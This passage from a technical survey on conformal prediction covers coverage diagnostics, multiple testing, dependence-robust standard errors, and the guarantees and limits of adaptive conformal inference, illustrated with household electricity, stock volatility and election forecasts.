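Reported tail coverage means little without this baseline. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) measures it on the last 20 steps of each series, where chance alone would lower it to 77%. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026), the baseline varies because the panels differ in length. For 100 Tokyo stocks with 100 forecasts each, tail coverage of 85% would be consistent with chance. For hourly returns of US stocks, with 500 forecasts each, a non-adaptive margin gave 63.6%, well below the 87.6% that chance alone would produce.

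Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, simulated how much coverage would vary between classes by chance alone. They calibrated image-recognition models on photographs and tested them on 50 sketches from each of about 1,000 classes. Average coverage was 86%, but 10–12% of classes were below 70%. A class with a true coverage of 90% would fall that low about once in 57,000 cases. Even if every class had a true coverage of 86%, only about one in 1,000 would, so bad luck cannot account for the result.

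The margin also varies by chance, as *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) sets out for subgroups. With n independent calibration scores and m outcomes per household, the standard deviation of a household's observed coverage is roughly √(0.09 × (1/n + 1/m)). For a global margin from 1,000 scores and 100 outcomes per household, this raises the standard deviation from 3.0 to 3.15 points, and the extra error moves all households in the same direction. With separate margins from 100 scores each, the standard deviation is 4.2 points. A household whose own margin is too small by chance really is under-covered until the supplier recalibrates.

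The table also assumes that the margin does not change in response to misses. If a method widens its intervals after each miss, the number of misses varies less than the binomial distribution predicts, so the method's tail coverage can exceed these figures.

### What the common measures leave out

Average coverage pools all misses. It was 90% for the 100 households under the global margin, although the ten volatile ones had 48%.

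Local coverage is the share of hits within a window of time. Gibbs and Candès use a moving window of 500 trading days, from 249 days before the current day to 250 days after it. They also plot the same moving average for simulated independent misses with probability 0.1 as a visual baseline. A window this long smooths over short crises, since twenty misses in twenty days instead of the expected two lower local coverage by only 3.6 points. Shorter windows are more sensitive but noisier. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports the largest gap between the miss rate and α in any window of 100 or 250 steps. This gap also needs a baseline, because some windows will have low coverage by chance. For example, 1,000 days contain ten separate windows of 100, and with independent misses at probability 0.1, the lowest coverage among the ten would average about 85%. Including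 overlapping windows can only lower that minimum.

Worst-group coverage, the lowest coverage in any group on a list, has the same bias. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, point out that the expected minimum of several noisy estimates is at most the smallest of their expected values, and usually lower. The bias grows when an auditor searches for the worst group. To compute worst-slab coverage, for instance, an auditor takes many weighted sums of the features and looks for the range of values with the lowest coverage, among ranges that hold a minimum share of the cases. In a simulation with eight features and 1,500 test cases, Braun and colleagues measured a worst-slab coverage of 79% for prediction sets that had exactly 90% coverage at every input.

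Tail coverage depends less on a single unit than the minimum does, but it ignores timing. Two households with 15 misses in 100 days have the same coverage even if one household's misses are scattered and the other's fall on consecutive days. Measures of runs capture this difference. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) uses the average length of a run of misses. With three misses in 15 outcomes, the average is 1.5 if the misses form a run of two and a run of one, and 3 if they are consecutive. The ideal value is slightly above 1, because independent misses with probability 0.1 give 1/0.9, or about 1.11, whereas an average of exactly 1 means that a hit follows every miss.

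The longest run of misses depends heavily on how much data there is. If misses are independent, a household has about a 1% chance of a run of five or more in 1,000 days. Among 100 such households, the chance that at least one has a run that long is about 60%.

Average width indicates how informative the intervals are, but a method can score well on it by making intervals too narrow to reach the target coverage. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of forecasts for Alzheimer's patients, separate margins per group gave narrower intervals than one margin for all, but they under-covered 71% of high-risk subgroups, compared with 44% for the single margin. The coefficient of variation of widths (their standard deviation divided by their mean) shows how much a method varies its intervals between cases. Tu and Giesecke count higher values as better, but random variation in width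 would also raise the coefficient.

The interval score is the width of the interval plus, when the outcome falls outside it, a penalty of 2/α times the outcome's distance from the nearer endpoint. For α = 0.1, a miss by 1 kilowatt-hour adds 20. Among the 100 households, the global margin had slightly narrower intervals on average than the separate margins, but its expected interval score is 6.11, compared with 4.95 for the separate margins. Lower is better, so the separate margins, which cover the volatile households, do better on this measure. Because the expected score is an average across households, it does not show which ones have high scores.

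### Why the worst units seem to recover

Suppose again that all 100 households have a true coverage of 90%. The ten with the lowest coverage in the first 100 days average 84.5%. In the next 100 days they average 90%, because their low coverage was due to chance. If the supplier had slightly widened these households' margins between the two periods, it would probably credit the recovery to the new margins.

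When units really differ, only part of the shortfall disappears. Suppose true coverage has a standard deviation of 4 points across households, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Observed coverage then has a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5 points, and true differences account for a share λ = 16/25 = 0.64 of the variance. A household observed at 80%, 10 points below the mean of 90%, has an expected true coverage of 90 − 0.64 × 10 = 83.6%. The expected recovery is 1 − λ times the gap, or 3.6 points. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the same expression for people an evaluator selects on noisy scores.

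The supplier can avoid this mistake by choosing the worst households from one period, leaving some equally bad households on the old margin, and comparing the methods on a later period. Selection also affects published comparisons. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main figure from 12 because a fixed margin clearly failed on them, so those four cannot show how often a fixed margin fails. They report that their adaptive method did well on all 12.

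New data help only if they come from the conditions of interest. Sharma and Dutta found that a class's coverage, accuracy and confidence on photographs had rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with its coverage on sketches, so an audit before the shift would have flagged mostly the wrong classes.

The calculation with λ also gives a better estimate of each unit's coverage. This method is called shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the mean, most strongly where data are scarce. A household with 80% coverage in only ten outcomes has λ = 16/(16 + 90), or about 0.15, and an estimate of 88.5%. The supplier can estimate the true variation between households by subtracting the binomial variance from the variance of the observed coverages. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines each subgroup's own average with a regression estimate in this way, and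 found the combination consistently more precise than either alone. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations with a similar result for subgroups in clinical trials. However, shrinkage also pulls the estimate for a household with a serious problem and little data towards the mean, so an estimate near 90% doesn't prove that the household's coverage is adequate.

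### Testing many units at once

An auditor who tests each of 100 well-covered households at the 5% level can expect up to five false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore treats flagging subgroups as a multiple-testing problem. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so the auditor flags a household only if its p-value is below 0.0005. The p-value here is the probability of at least as many misses as the household had, if its true coverage were 90%. With 100 outcomes, a household needs at least 22 misses to be flagged, so the auditor would not flag household 37, which had 16.

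The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/100, and flags that household and all those before it. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged households at 5% or less. If the ten volatile households are already on the list, an eleventh household needs only 19 misses to be flagged.

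Both corrections require accurate p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits of 26 separate groups and paired each of four tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Two of the four tests still produced far too many false flags at the group sizes it considered.

Reducing false alarms also means missing more under-covered households. A household with a true coverage of 85% has only about a 4% chance of reaching 22 misses in 100 days. To detect such a household with 80% probability, the supplier needs roughly 250 outcomes if it tests that household alone and 660 if it applies the Bonferroni correction for 100 households.

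Testing is nearly useless for very small groups. With ten outcomes, a single test at the 5% level requires at least four misses, and a household with a true coverage of 80% has that many only 12% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a disparity must be to be significant in a group of a given size. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, marks groups below a minimum size instead of testing them and warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence of no disparity.

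### Using a classifier to find under-coverage

All these tests need a list of units or groups. Braun and colleagues developed a test that instead looks for under-coverage anywhere in the features. If coverage is 90% at every input, the features contain no information about which intervals will miss, and no model can predict hits better than one that always gives a probability of 0.9. A model that does better is evidence that coverage varies. They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT.

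1. Take test cases that played no part in fitting or calibration, and record for each whether the outcome fell inside its interval.
2. Divide the cases into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them to predict a hit from the features, and apply it to the fifth. Repeat until every case has a prediction from a classifier that did not see it.
3. Note whether each predicted probability is above or below 0.9.
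4. If it is above, score the case +0.1 for a hit and −0.9 for a miss. If it is below, score −0.1 for a hit and +0.9 for a miss. A prediction of exactly 0.9 scores zero.
5. Average the scores.

If a classifier always identifies correctly whether true coverage is above or below the 0.9 target, its expected score equals the mean absolute gap between true coverage and the target. Among the 100 households, a classifier that recognised the volatile ones would score about 0.9 × 4.64 + 0.1 × 42.0 = 8.4 percentage points. A classifier that misclassifies some cases scores less in expectation, so the expected score is a lower bound on the mean gap. A score clearly above zero shows that coverage is uneven, but a score near zero may only mean that the classifier was too weak.

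In the simulation with eight features, only one of which affected how noisy the outcomes were, Braun and colleagues compared a global margin with sets that had 90% coverage everywhere. The true mean gap under the global margin was 9.8 points, and the test estimated 9.1. For the sets with 90% coverage everywhere, it estimated −0.5, a difference from zero that chance could explain. A common alternative clusters the cases by their features and averages the clusters' coverage gaps. It gave 1.6 points for the global margin and 1.4 for the other sets, hardly distinguishing them, because clusters formed from all eight features mostly mixed easy and hard cases.

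The choice of classifier matters a good deal. On eight real data sets, LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees and the suggested default, recovered on average 69% of the largest gap that any method found, while the clustering approach recovered 34%. Splitting the scores into over-coverage and under-coverage also shows the supplier where to narrow intervals and where to widen them.

Braun and colleagues assume independent test cases. Daily readings from one household violate this assumption, and random folds would put neighbouring days in both the training and test sets. Keeping whole weeks or months in the same fold would reduce the problem.

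### When misses depend on one another

A binomial test assumes that the 100 days are independent. If a cold spell or a faulty heat pump causes misses on several days in a row, the 100 days carry less information than the test assumes. Suppose the correlation between misses is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each additional day of separation. The variance of observed coverage is then nearly three times what it would be under independence, so 100 days carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. The standard deviation rises from 3.0 to 5.2 percentage points, and household 37's coverage of 84% is no longer unusual.

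Average coverage varies more when households' misses are positively correlated. For 100 households over 100 days, its standard deviation would be 0.3 points if all 10,000 outcomes were independent, but 1 point if misses on the same day had a correlation of 0.1 between households.

*Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) derives a standard error for the case where a forecaster calibrates once on n consecutive cases and then counts hits over the next m. If the scores are independent, the standard error is √(α(1−α)(1/n + 1/m)). To allow for dependence over time, the paper replaces α(1−α) with the sum of the covariances between hits at all time lags, which is larger when misses cluster.

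To estimate that sum, they divide the calibration period into consecutive blocks and compute the share of hits in each. If hits are independent, the shares differ little between long blocks, but if misses cluster, some blocks contain many misses and others few. The estimate is the variance of the shares multiplied by the block length. They then divide the gap between observed and target coverage by the resulting standard error and, at the 5% level, reject if the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

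They tried the test on two simulated series whose volatility changes over time. One came from an ARCH model, in which a large movement today raises tomorrow's variance, and the other from a stochastic volatility model, in which volatility follows its own persistent random path. The target was correct in both, so every rejection was a false alarm. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test rejected in 10,000 runs, with equally long calibration and test periods.

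| Model | Cases in each period | Standard error for independent scores | Block standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH | 512 | 14.38% | 10.54% |
| ARCH | 524,288 | 16.04% | 5.49% |
| Stochastic volatility | 512 | 30.57% | 12.92% |
| Stochastic volatility | 524,288 | 32.10% | 5.61% |

More data did not improve the test that ignored dependence, because its standard error stayed too small by the same factor. The block version's rates approached 5% only in long series. With a wider cut-off that allows for the small number of blocks, however, they were already 4.75% and 6.19% at 512 cases.

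Some series have long memory: their correlations fade so slowly that the sum of the correlations is infinite. In the most persistent series that Zhai and colleagues simulated, observed coverage over more than a million cases still ranged from 84.3% to 94.0% in the middle 95% of runs. Tests using two standard corrections for dependence rejected about 44% of the time. For such series, Zhai and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of coverage errors by repeating calibration and testing on many short stretches of the calibration data and rescaling the results, which lowered the rejection rate to 5.65%.

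They also applied it to hourly electricity demand in New England, using one year (8,760 hours) for calibration and the next for testing. Coverage was about 91.2%. The standard error would be 0.45 percentage points if the scores were independent, so the simple test rejected the 90% target, but the test that allowed for long memory did not.

A household can pass a test of its miss rate and still have all its misses in one month. *Testing Marginal and Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction for Non-Stationary Time Series* (Retzlaff, Schlembach and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tests for dependence between misses. The tests come from banking, where risk managers check whether losses exceed a forecast limit too often or in clusters. On simulated, electricity and financial series, they revealed problems that average coverage and interval width had not.

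The corrected standard errors of Zhai and colleagues assume that the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time). A long run of misses may come from persistent errors while coverage remains stable at 90%, or from a lasting change that has made the margin too small. The two can look the same over a short record, and a supplier that waits for a significant result before widening the margin may wait months.

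## What does adaptive conformal inference correct, and what does it leave uncorrected?

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) replaces the fixed α of split conformal prediction with an adaptive level α_t, which changes after every outcome. At time t, the margin is the 1 − α_t quantile of past scores. A level of 0.10 gives the 90% quantile and a level of 0.05 gives the 95% quantile, so a lower level means a wider interval. When the outcome arrives, the forecaster computes the next level as

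α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès proved that this simple rule brings the long-run miss rate to α for any sequence of data. The proof says nothing about which units have the misses, or about how wide the intervals are.

### Ten rounds of the update

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The table shows ten days, including three misses, for a household whose past errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt-hour.

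| Day | Level | Margin | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 1.64 | hit | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 1.64 | hit | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 1.64 | miss | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 1.66 | miss | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 1.68 | hit | 0.0925 |
| 6 | 0.0925 | 1.68 | hit | 0.0930 |
| 7 | 0.0930 | 1.68 | hit | 0.0935 |
| 8 | 0.0935 | 1.68 | miss | 0.0890 |
| 9 | 0.0890 | 1.70 | hit | 0.0895 |
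| 10 | 0.0895 | 1.70 | hit | 0.0900 |

Three misses in ten days is three times the target rate, but the margin has grown by only about 3%.

The update is based on the idea that old errors can still be useful after a shift if the forecaster uses a different quantile. For example, if the standard deviation of the household's errors rises from 1 to 1.3, the margin for 90% coverage rises from 1.64 to 2.14. That is the 96.75% quantile of the old errors, so a level of 0.0325 would restore 90% coverage. The forecaster does not know this number, but misses lower the level towards it, and hits raise the level again if it falls too far.

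Gibbs and Candès also tried replacing the latest outcome in the formula with an average of all past outcomes, weighted toward recent ones. The level moved more smoothly, but the results were almost identical.

The update is a form of gradient descent on the pinball loss that adjusts the level. Many later papers adjust the margin directly, using q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α). With α = 0.1, a miss then adds 0.9η to the margin and a hit subtracts 0.1η.

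### Why the long-run miss rate approaches the target

The proof assumes nothing about the data or the forecasting model. It relies on the conventions that a level below 0 gives an infinitely wide interval and a level above 1 gives an empty set.

1. An infinite interval cannot miss, so a level below 0 always rises at the next step. Only a level of at least 0 can fall, and it falls by less than γ. The level therefore never drops below −γ.
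2. An empty set always misses, so a level above 1 always falls at the next step. By the same reasoning, the level never exceeds 1 + γ.
3. Add up the updates from time 1 to time T. All the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses).
4. Rearranging gives (number of misses)/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT). Both levels are bounded, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows.

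If the level starts at 0.1, the gap between the miss rate and the target after T days is at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.005 and a 10% target, the gap could be as large as about 36 percentage points after 500 trading days (two years), which allows any miss rate up to 46%. After 5,000 days (20 years), the limit is about 3.6 points, which allows miss rates between 6.4% and 13.6%.

The bound allows the same deviation above and below the target, but the proof gives a tighter limit on excess misses. The level starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.005, so the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21. That limits the miss rate to 14.2% after 500 days and 10.4% after 5,000. The number of misses can fall short of the target by up to 181, because the level can rise much further than it can fall.

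Much of the early error comes from a poor starting level. Gibbs and Candès show this with a simplified calculation that ignores random variation. If the right level is 0.02 but the method starts at 0.1 with γ = 0.005, the miss rate is about 17% at first and averages 12.9% over the first 500 rounds. They conclude that no substantially better general bound is possible without assumptions about the starting level.

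The guarantee applies to average coverage over the whole record, so coverage can still be poor for a period. During a long calm spell, hits might raise the level to 0.3. The limit on excess misses is then 0.305/0.005 = 61 instead of 21, so up to 71 of the next 100 intervals could miss. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) also notes that long-run guarantees of this kind do not by themselves prevent under-coverage in a particular window. ACI does not guarantee a 90% probability of coverage at each step either, and *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) describes this as the trade-off for adapting to unknown shifts.

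### The step size trade-off

A larger step size responds faster to a shift but makes the level less stable when nothing has changed. The next table compares three step sizes for a household whose level starts at 0.1. The middle row assumes that the standard deviation of the household's errors suddenly triples and that the supplier keeps using the old errors as calibration data. The last row assumes that the errors are exchangeable and that the supplier knows their quantiles exactly. It uses a formula from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2022), which gives the variance of the probability of a miss as about γα(1 − α)/2.

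| | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most misses above the target number | 101 | 21 | 3 |
| Days until the level reaches zero after errors triple | about 270 | about 55 | about 6 |
| Typical fluctuation of the miss probability without a shift | 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 4.7 points |

Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 for their experiments because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it follow the shifts they observed. Larger step sizes also protected against the shifts, while very small ones gave results similar to a fixed level.

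Fluctuation in the level also widens the intervals. Zaffran and colleagues proved that when the scores are exchangeable and their distribution has a typical shape, ACI's intervals are wider on average than those from a fixed level, by an amount roughly proportional to γ. For normal errors and 99% coverage, they are 1.59% wider with γ = 0.03 and 3.38% wider with γ = 0.05.

Adaptation is more useful when errors persist. In one simulated example, each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus a small random change. Over 500 forecasts, a fixed level covered 72.6% of outcomes, even though the calibration data were updated throughout. ACI covered 90% with a step size of γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. The fixed level missed many outcomes in a row, whereas ACI recovered after a delay, which was shorter with the larger step size. In further simulations, the step size that gave the narrowest intervals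 first grew as errors became more persistent, then shrank. Several later methods choose the step size automatically.

### When the distribution changes slowly

Gibbs and Candès obtained a result about individual time steps as well as the long-run average, under some assumptions about the shift. They assumed that the data follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state, such as a calm or turbulent market, changes at random and determines the distribution of the data. They also assumed that the score and its quantiles stay fixed, and that the method has run long enough for the effect of the starting level to disappear.

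Each state has its own best level, at which exactly a share α of outcomes would miss. Let D be the average distance that this best level moves in one step. The average squared gap between the actual probability of a miss and α is then at most

L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2,

where L measures how strongly the miss probability responds to the level, and is 1 in the ideal case. The first term is the cost of lagging behind the shift, and it falls as γ grows. The second is the cost of fluctuation, which rises with γ. Their sum is smallest at γ = √(2D), so faster shifts call for larger steps.

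For example, γ = 0.005 is the best choice if the best level moves by an average of 0.0000125 per step. The bound on the average squared gap is then 0.005, or a typical gap of up to 7 percentage points around the 10% target. Even with no movement, the bound only limits the typical gap to 5 points, which is much looser than the 1.5 points in the table, where errors were assumed to be exchangeable. The formula is also hard to use because nobody knows D in advance.

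The result averages over states, so the miss rate in one state can still be too high. Gibbs and Candès note that the miss rate may remain biased in states with more variable outcomes, and that long stays in such states make the misses cluster.

### Stock volatility and election night

Their first experiment predicted the volatility of individual stocks, measured as the squared daily return. The forecasts came from GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which the variance of tomorrow's return depends on today's squared return and today's variance. They refitted the model every day to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. The score was the absolute error divided by the forecast, and the margin was a quantile of the last 1,250 scores. ACI adjusted the level with γ = 0.005, while the comparison method kept it at 0.1.

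Gibbs and Candès plotted coverage in moving windows of 500 days for Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and the mortgage company Fannie Mae. With a fixed level, coverage moved far from 90% for long periods, and the intervals failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. With adaptive conformal inference (ACI), coverage for all four companies stayed within the range that independent misses at a 10% rate would produce.

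The fixed level failed even though new scores entered the calibration data every day. A hundred days into a crisis, only 8% of the last 1,250 scores come from it, so the quantile still mainly reflects calmer times. ACI can react sooner because it moves to a higher quantile of the same scores.

Gibbs and Candès picked these four stocks from twelve because the fixed level failed on them, so the plots exaggerate how much an average stock would gain from ACI. The long windows could also hide a slow response.

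ACI's coverage swung much further from 90% when the score was the plain absolute error instead of the error divided by the forecast. Plain errors grow and shrink with market volatility, so the level needed for 90% coverage moves more and the update has more to correct. A larger step size reduced these swings but did not remove them.

The second experiment used county results from the 2020 US presidential election. On election night, *The Washington Post* had used conformalized quantile regression to predict vote totals in counties that were still counting. These counties are not exchangeable with those that had already reported, since eastern counties tend to report before western ones and small rural counties before large urban ones.

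Gibbs and Candès recreated the main parts of this method for about 3,000 counties. They predicted Joe Biden's votes relative to the Democratic total in the previous election, using each county's ethnic make-up, age, sex, income and education. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone. They started predicting after the first 500 counties and refitted the model for each new one.

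In moving windows of 300 counties, coverage with the fixed level dropped sharply when the sequence entered a new time zone. ACI's coverage stayed close to 90%, varying about as much as it would if misses were independent. Counties were ordered randomly within each time zone, which left out the reporting delay in urban counties, so the test included only part of the shift on a real election night. Each county also appeared only once, and coverage in a window of 300 mixed counties does not show whether a particular group, such as urban counties, was under-covered.

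In both experiments, each outcome was known before the next forecast. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem, along with the choice of step size and tests in more domains.

### One level for many households

In the stock experiment, each stock had its own adaptive level. An electricity supplier might instead keep one level for all its customers and update it with every meter reading, because pooling gives the supplier far more feedback. The guarantee then applies only to the pooled miss rate.

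In the earlier example, 90 steady and ten volatile households share a margin of 1.93, which gives the steady households 95% coverage and the volatile ones 48%. On an average day, the intervals miss for about 4.8 steady and 5.2 volatile households, or ten in total. Those ten misses lower the level by 10 × 0.0045 = 0.045, and the 90 hits raise it by 90 × 0.0005 = 0.045. The level therefore stays the same on average, even though more than half of the volatile households' intervals miss.

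The long-run guarantee holds, but collecting more data does not even out coverage between volatile and steady households, because the update uses only the total number of misses. Starting with a wider margin does not help either. A margin of 3 would cover 68% of outcomes for volatile households and 99.7% for steady ones, or 96.6% overall. Because overall coverage would be above the target, the update would narrow the intervals until the margin was back near 1.93.

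Pooled ACI corrects a shift that changes the average. If the number of volatile households rises from 10 to 30, the extra misses lower the level until overall coverage returns to 90%. The volatile households still get only 67% coverage, as they do with recalibration on the new mix. If just one household becomes volatile, the pooled miss rate hardly changes, so ACI hardly adjusts the level.

Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that ACI sets its margin without using the features of the current case, so it cannot give a volatile household a different margin from a steady one, even if the two are easy to tell apart. A score that already accounts for each household's volatility would reduce the resulting gap in coverage between them, but ACI's update would not.

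Tracking a separate level for each household restores each one's long-run guarantee. But the guarantee is weak at first. With γ = 0.005, a household could have up to 31 misses in its first 100 days. The supplier also loses the advantage of learning from many customers at once.

### Meeting the guarantee with useless intervals

The supplier could ignore its data and, in each ten-day cycle, give every household an interval containing every possible value for nine days and an empty set on the tenth. The sets would contain the actual value on nine of the ten days, so coverage would be exactly 90% after each cycle.

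Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, use this strategy to show how little a long-run guarantee requires. It satisfies the guarantee better than ACI does, because its number of misses is never more than 0.9 away from the target, whereas ACI with γ = 0.005 can have 21 too many or 181 too few.

The strategy also does well on more demanding measures, with 90% coverage for every household and every ten-day period. After 100 days, its tail coverage is 90%, compared with the 84.5% expected by chance for 100 correctly calibrated households. Good coverage by unit and by period is therefore not enough to show that intervals are useful.

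One safeguard is to report interval width alongside coverage, including the share of intervals that are infinite or empty. Another is to require 90% coverage separately among rounds with the same margin, which Bastani and colleagues call threshold calibration. The useless strategy fails this test because its infinite intervals have 100% coverage and its empty sets 0%. Ramalingam and colleagues describe the same problem as hedging between margins with very different coverage.

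### Infinite intervals as the price of the proof

ACI's guarantee relies on the same two extreme sets, although ACI does not follow a fixed cycle. The first step of the proof works only because an infinite interval cannot miss. If the supplier instead capped the margin at the largest past error, and each new error exceeded all earlier ones, every interval would miss. No method with such a cap can therefore guarantee a 10% miss rate for every sequence.

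A lower limit on the level can prevent infinite intervals. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (2024) says such a limit may be sensible in practice, but the bounds on the miss rate may then no longer hold.

The household whose errors triple now needs a margin of 4.93, but fewer than one in a million of its old errors were that large. If the supplier keeps using the old errors, the level falls to around zero and stays there. The finite intervals miss about 28% of the time, so about 65% of the intervals have to be infinite to bring the overall miss rate down to the guaranteed 10%. Replacing the old errors with recent ones largely solves this problem, because the finite margins can then grow to the size the household needs.

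A larger step size γ makes infinite intervals more common, even without a shift. When scores are exchangeable, the level must fall almost seven standard deviations below 0.1 to reach zero with γ = 0.005, but only about two with γ = 0.05. Zaffran and colleagues found that larger steps brought coverage closer to the target in their simulations but also produced more infinite intervals. A single infinite interval makes the average width infinite, so they reported the median width or replaced infinite widths with a large finite value. Both choices can hide how often the method produced infinite intervals.

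When the supplier adjusts the margin directly, it needs to know the largest possible score, B. A margin above B covers every possible outcome and replaces the infinite interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the corresponding bound on the gap as (B + η)/(ηT) for a constant step η. The interval is finite, but it still gives the supplier no information about the household's consumption beyond what is physically possible.

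Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, proved that a constant step size keeps the margin from converging, even with a fixed model and independent data from one distribution. The margin will infinitely often be so small that it covers nothing and infinitely often so large that it covers everything, though these events can be extremely rare when the step is small. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, such as in proportion to t^(−0.6), the margin converges to the correct quantile and the long-run guarantee still holds. However, the margin then responds slowly to shifts that occur late in the sequence. The forecaster can increase the step size again after detecting a shift, and the long-run guarantee still holds if such resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too fast.

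Some of this instability is unavoidable. If the supplier knew the correct margin and used it for a million independent outcomes, the number of misses would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 300. ACI with γ = 0.005 allows at most 21 misses more than the target, so it would have to depart from the correct margin to stay within that limit.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out when such limits increase coverage errors. They considered methods whose miss rate must stay within κT^(−β) of the target at every time T, for any data, where κ is a constant. When the data are independent, a method can meet the limit for β up to 1/2 and still have coverage errors that grow no faster than those of split conformal prediction. Above 1/2, which includes ACI with a constant step (β = 1), the limit itself forces larger errors.

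Gui and colleagues' own method uses split conformal prediction until one more miss or hit would break the limit. It then issues a set containing every possible outcome if a miss would break the limit, or an empty set if a hit would. In simulations with 250,000 steps, ACI with shrinking steps and the same guarantee produced intervals that departed from the ideal ones more often than their method's did, for all three values of β they tried. But these simulations used independent data from a single distribution. After a lasting shift, a method that depends on old scores could repeatedly issue the set containing every possible outcome, and Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative in that case.

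## How can coverage be kept near the target within short periods?

ACI's long-run guarantee also limits the error in any shorter window, but only loosely. Over w rounds starting at time s, the updates add up to

α_{s+w} = α_s + γ(αw − number of misses).

The level always lies between −γ and 1 + γ, so the miss rate in the window differs from α by at most (1 + 2γ)/(γw). For γ = 0.005 and the 500-day windows in which Gibbs and Candès measured local coverage, this bound is about 0.40. Half of the intervals over those two years could miss without violating the guarantee.

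A larger step size tightens the bound. The table gives the largest possible gap between the miss rate and a 10% target, with "no limit" where the bound allows every interval to miss.

| Window | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | no limit | no limit |
| 100 rounds | no limit | 22 points |
| 500 rounds | 40 points | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 rounds | 10 points | 1.1 points |

The worst case for γ = 0.005 is unlikely because it requires a level near 1 when the window opens, and a level of 0.1 would take 1,800 consecutive hits to rise that far. If the window opens at a level of 0.1, the limit is again 21 excess misses, or 4.2 percentage points over 500 rounds.

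The larger step size makes the interval widths fluctuate more. Suppose a steady household's errors have a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt-hour and its margin is 1.64. With γ = 0.05, one miss raises the margin to 1.92, a second consecutive miss raises it to 2.58, and a third makes the interval infinite. With γ = 0.005, the margin after three misses is only 1.71. Even if the miss probability stays at 10%, three misses in a row happen about once every three years. The methods below try to respond quickly to real shifts without reacting this strongly to chance misses.

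### What regret measures

Most of these methods come from online learning, where researchers judge a sequence of decisions by its regret. Here, regret is the total pinball loss of the margins a method used minus that of the best single margin chosen in hindsight. A method has low regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Low regret rules out the useless strategy of alternating between all-inclusive and empty intervals, because that strategy's pinball loss stays far above that of a sensible fixed margin.

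A method can have low regret over the whole record and still do badly for a period. Suppose a household's errors are 1 kilowatt-hour for 950 days and 100 kilowatt-hours for the next 50 days. Over all 1,000 days, the best fixed margin is 1, so a supplier that always uses 1 has no regret, although it misses on each of the last 50 days. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures regret within every window of a given length, comparing the method with the best fixed margin for that window. In the last 50 days, the best margin is 100, and the supplier's regret is 0.9 × 99 per day.

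Low regret doesn't guarantee coverage either. If a household's errors are always exactly 3 and its supplier uses a margin of 3 − 1/√t on day t, every interval misses, but by less and less. The loss on day t is 0.9/√t, which adds up to less than 180 over 10,000 days, or an average of less than 0.018 per day. A fixed margin of 3 would have no loss, so average regret shrinks towards zero while coverage stays at 0%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) discusses the opposite case, where the margin is 3 + 1/√t and coverage is 100%.

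These examples work because all the scores are equal, so a tiny change in the margin turns every hit into a miss. If the scores were independent draws from a smooth distribution, a margin close to the best one would also have coverage close to 90%. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth showed that the usual regret guarantees imply coverage for independent draws from one distribution, but not for arbitrary data. Proving coverage for arbitrary data therefore requires a separate argument or a stricter kind of regret.

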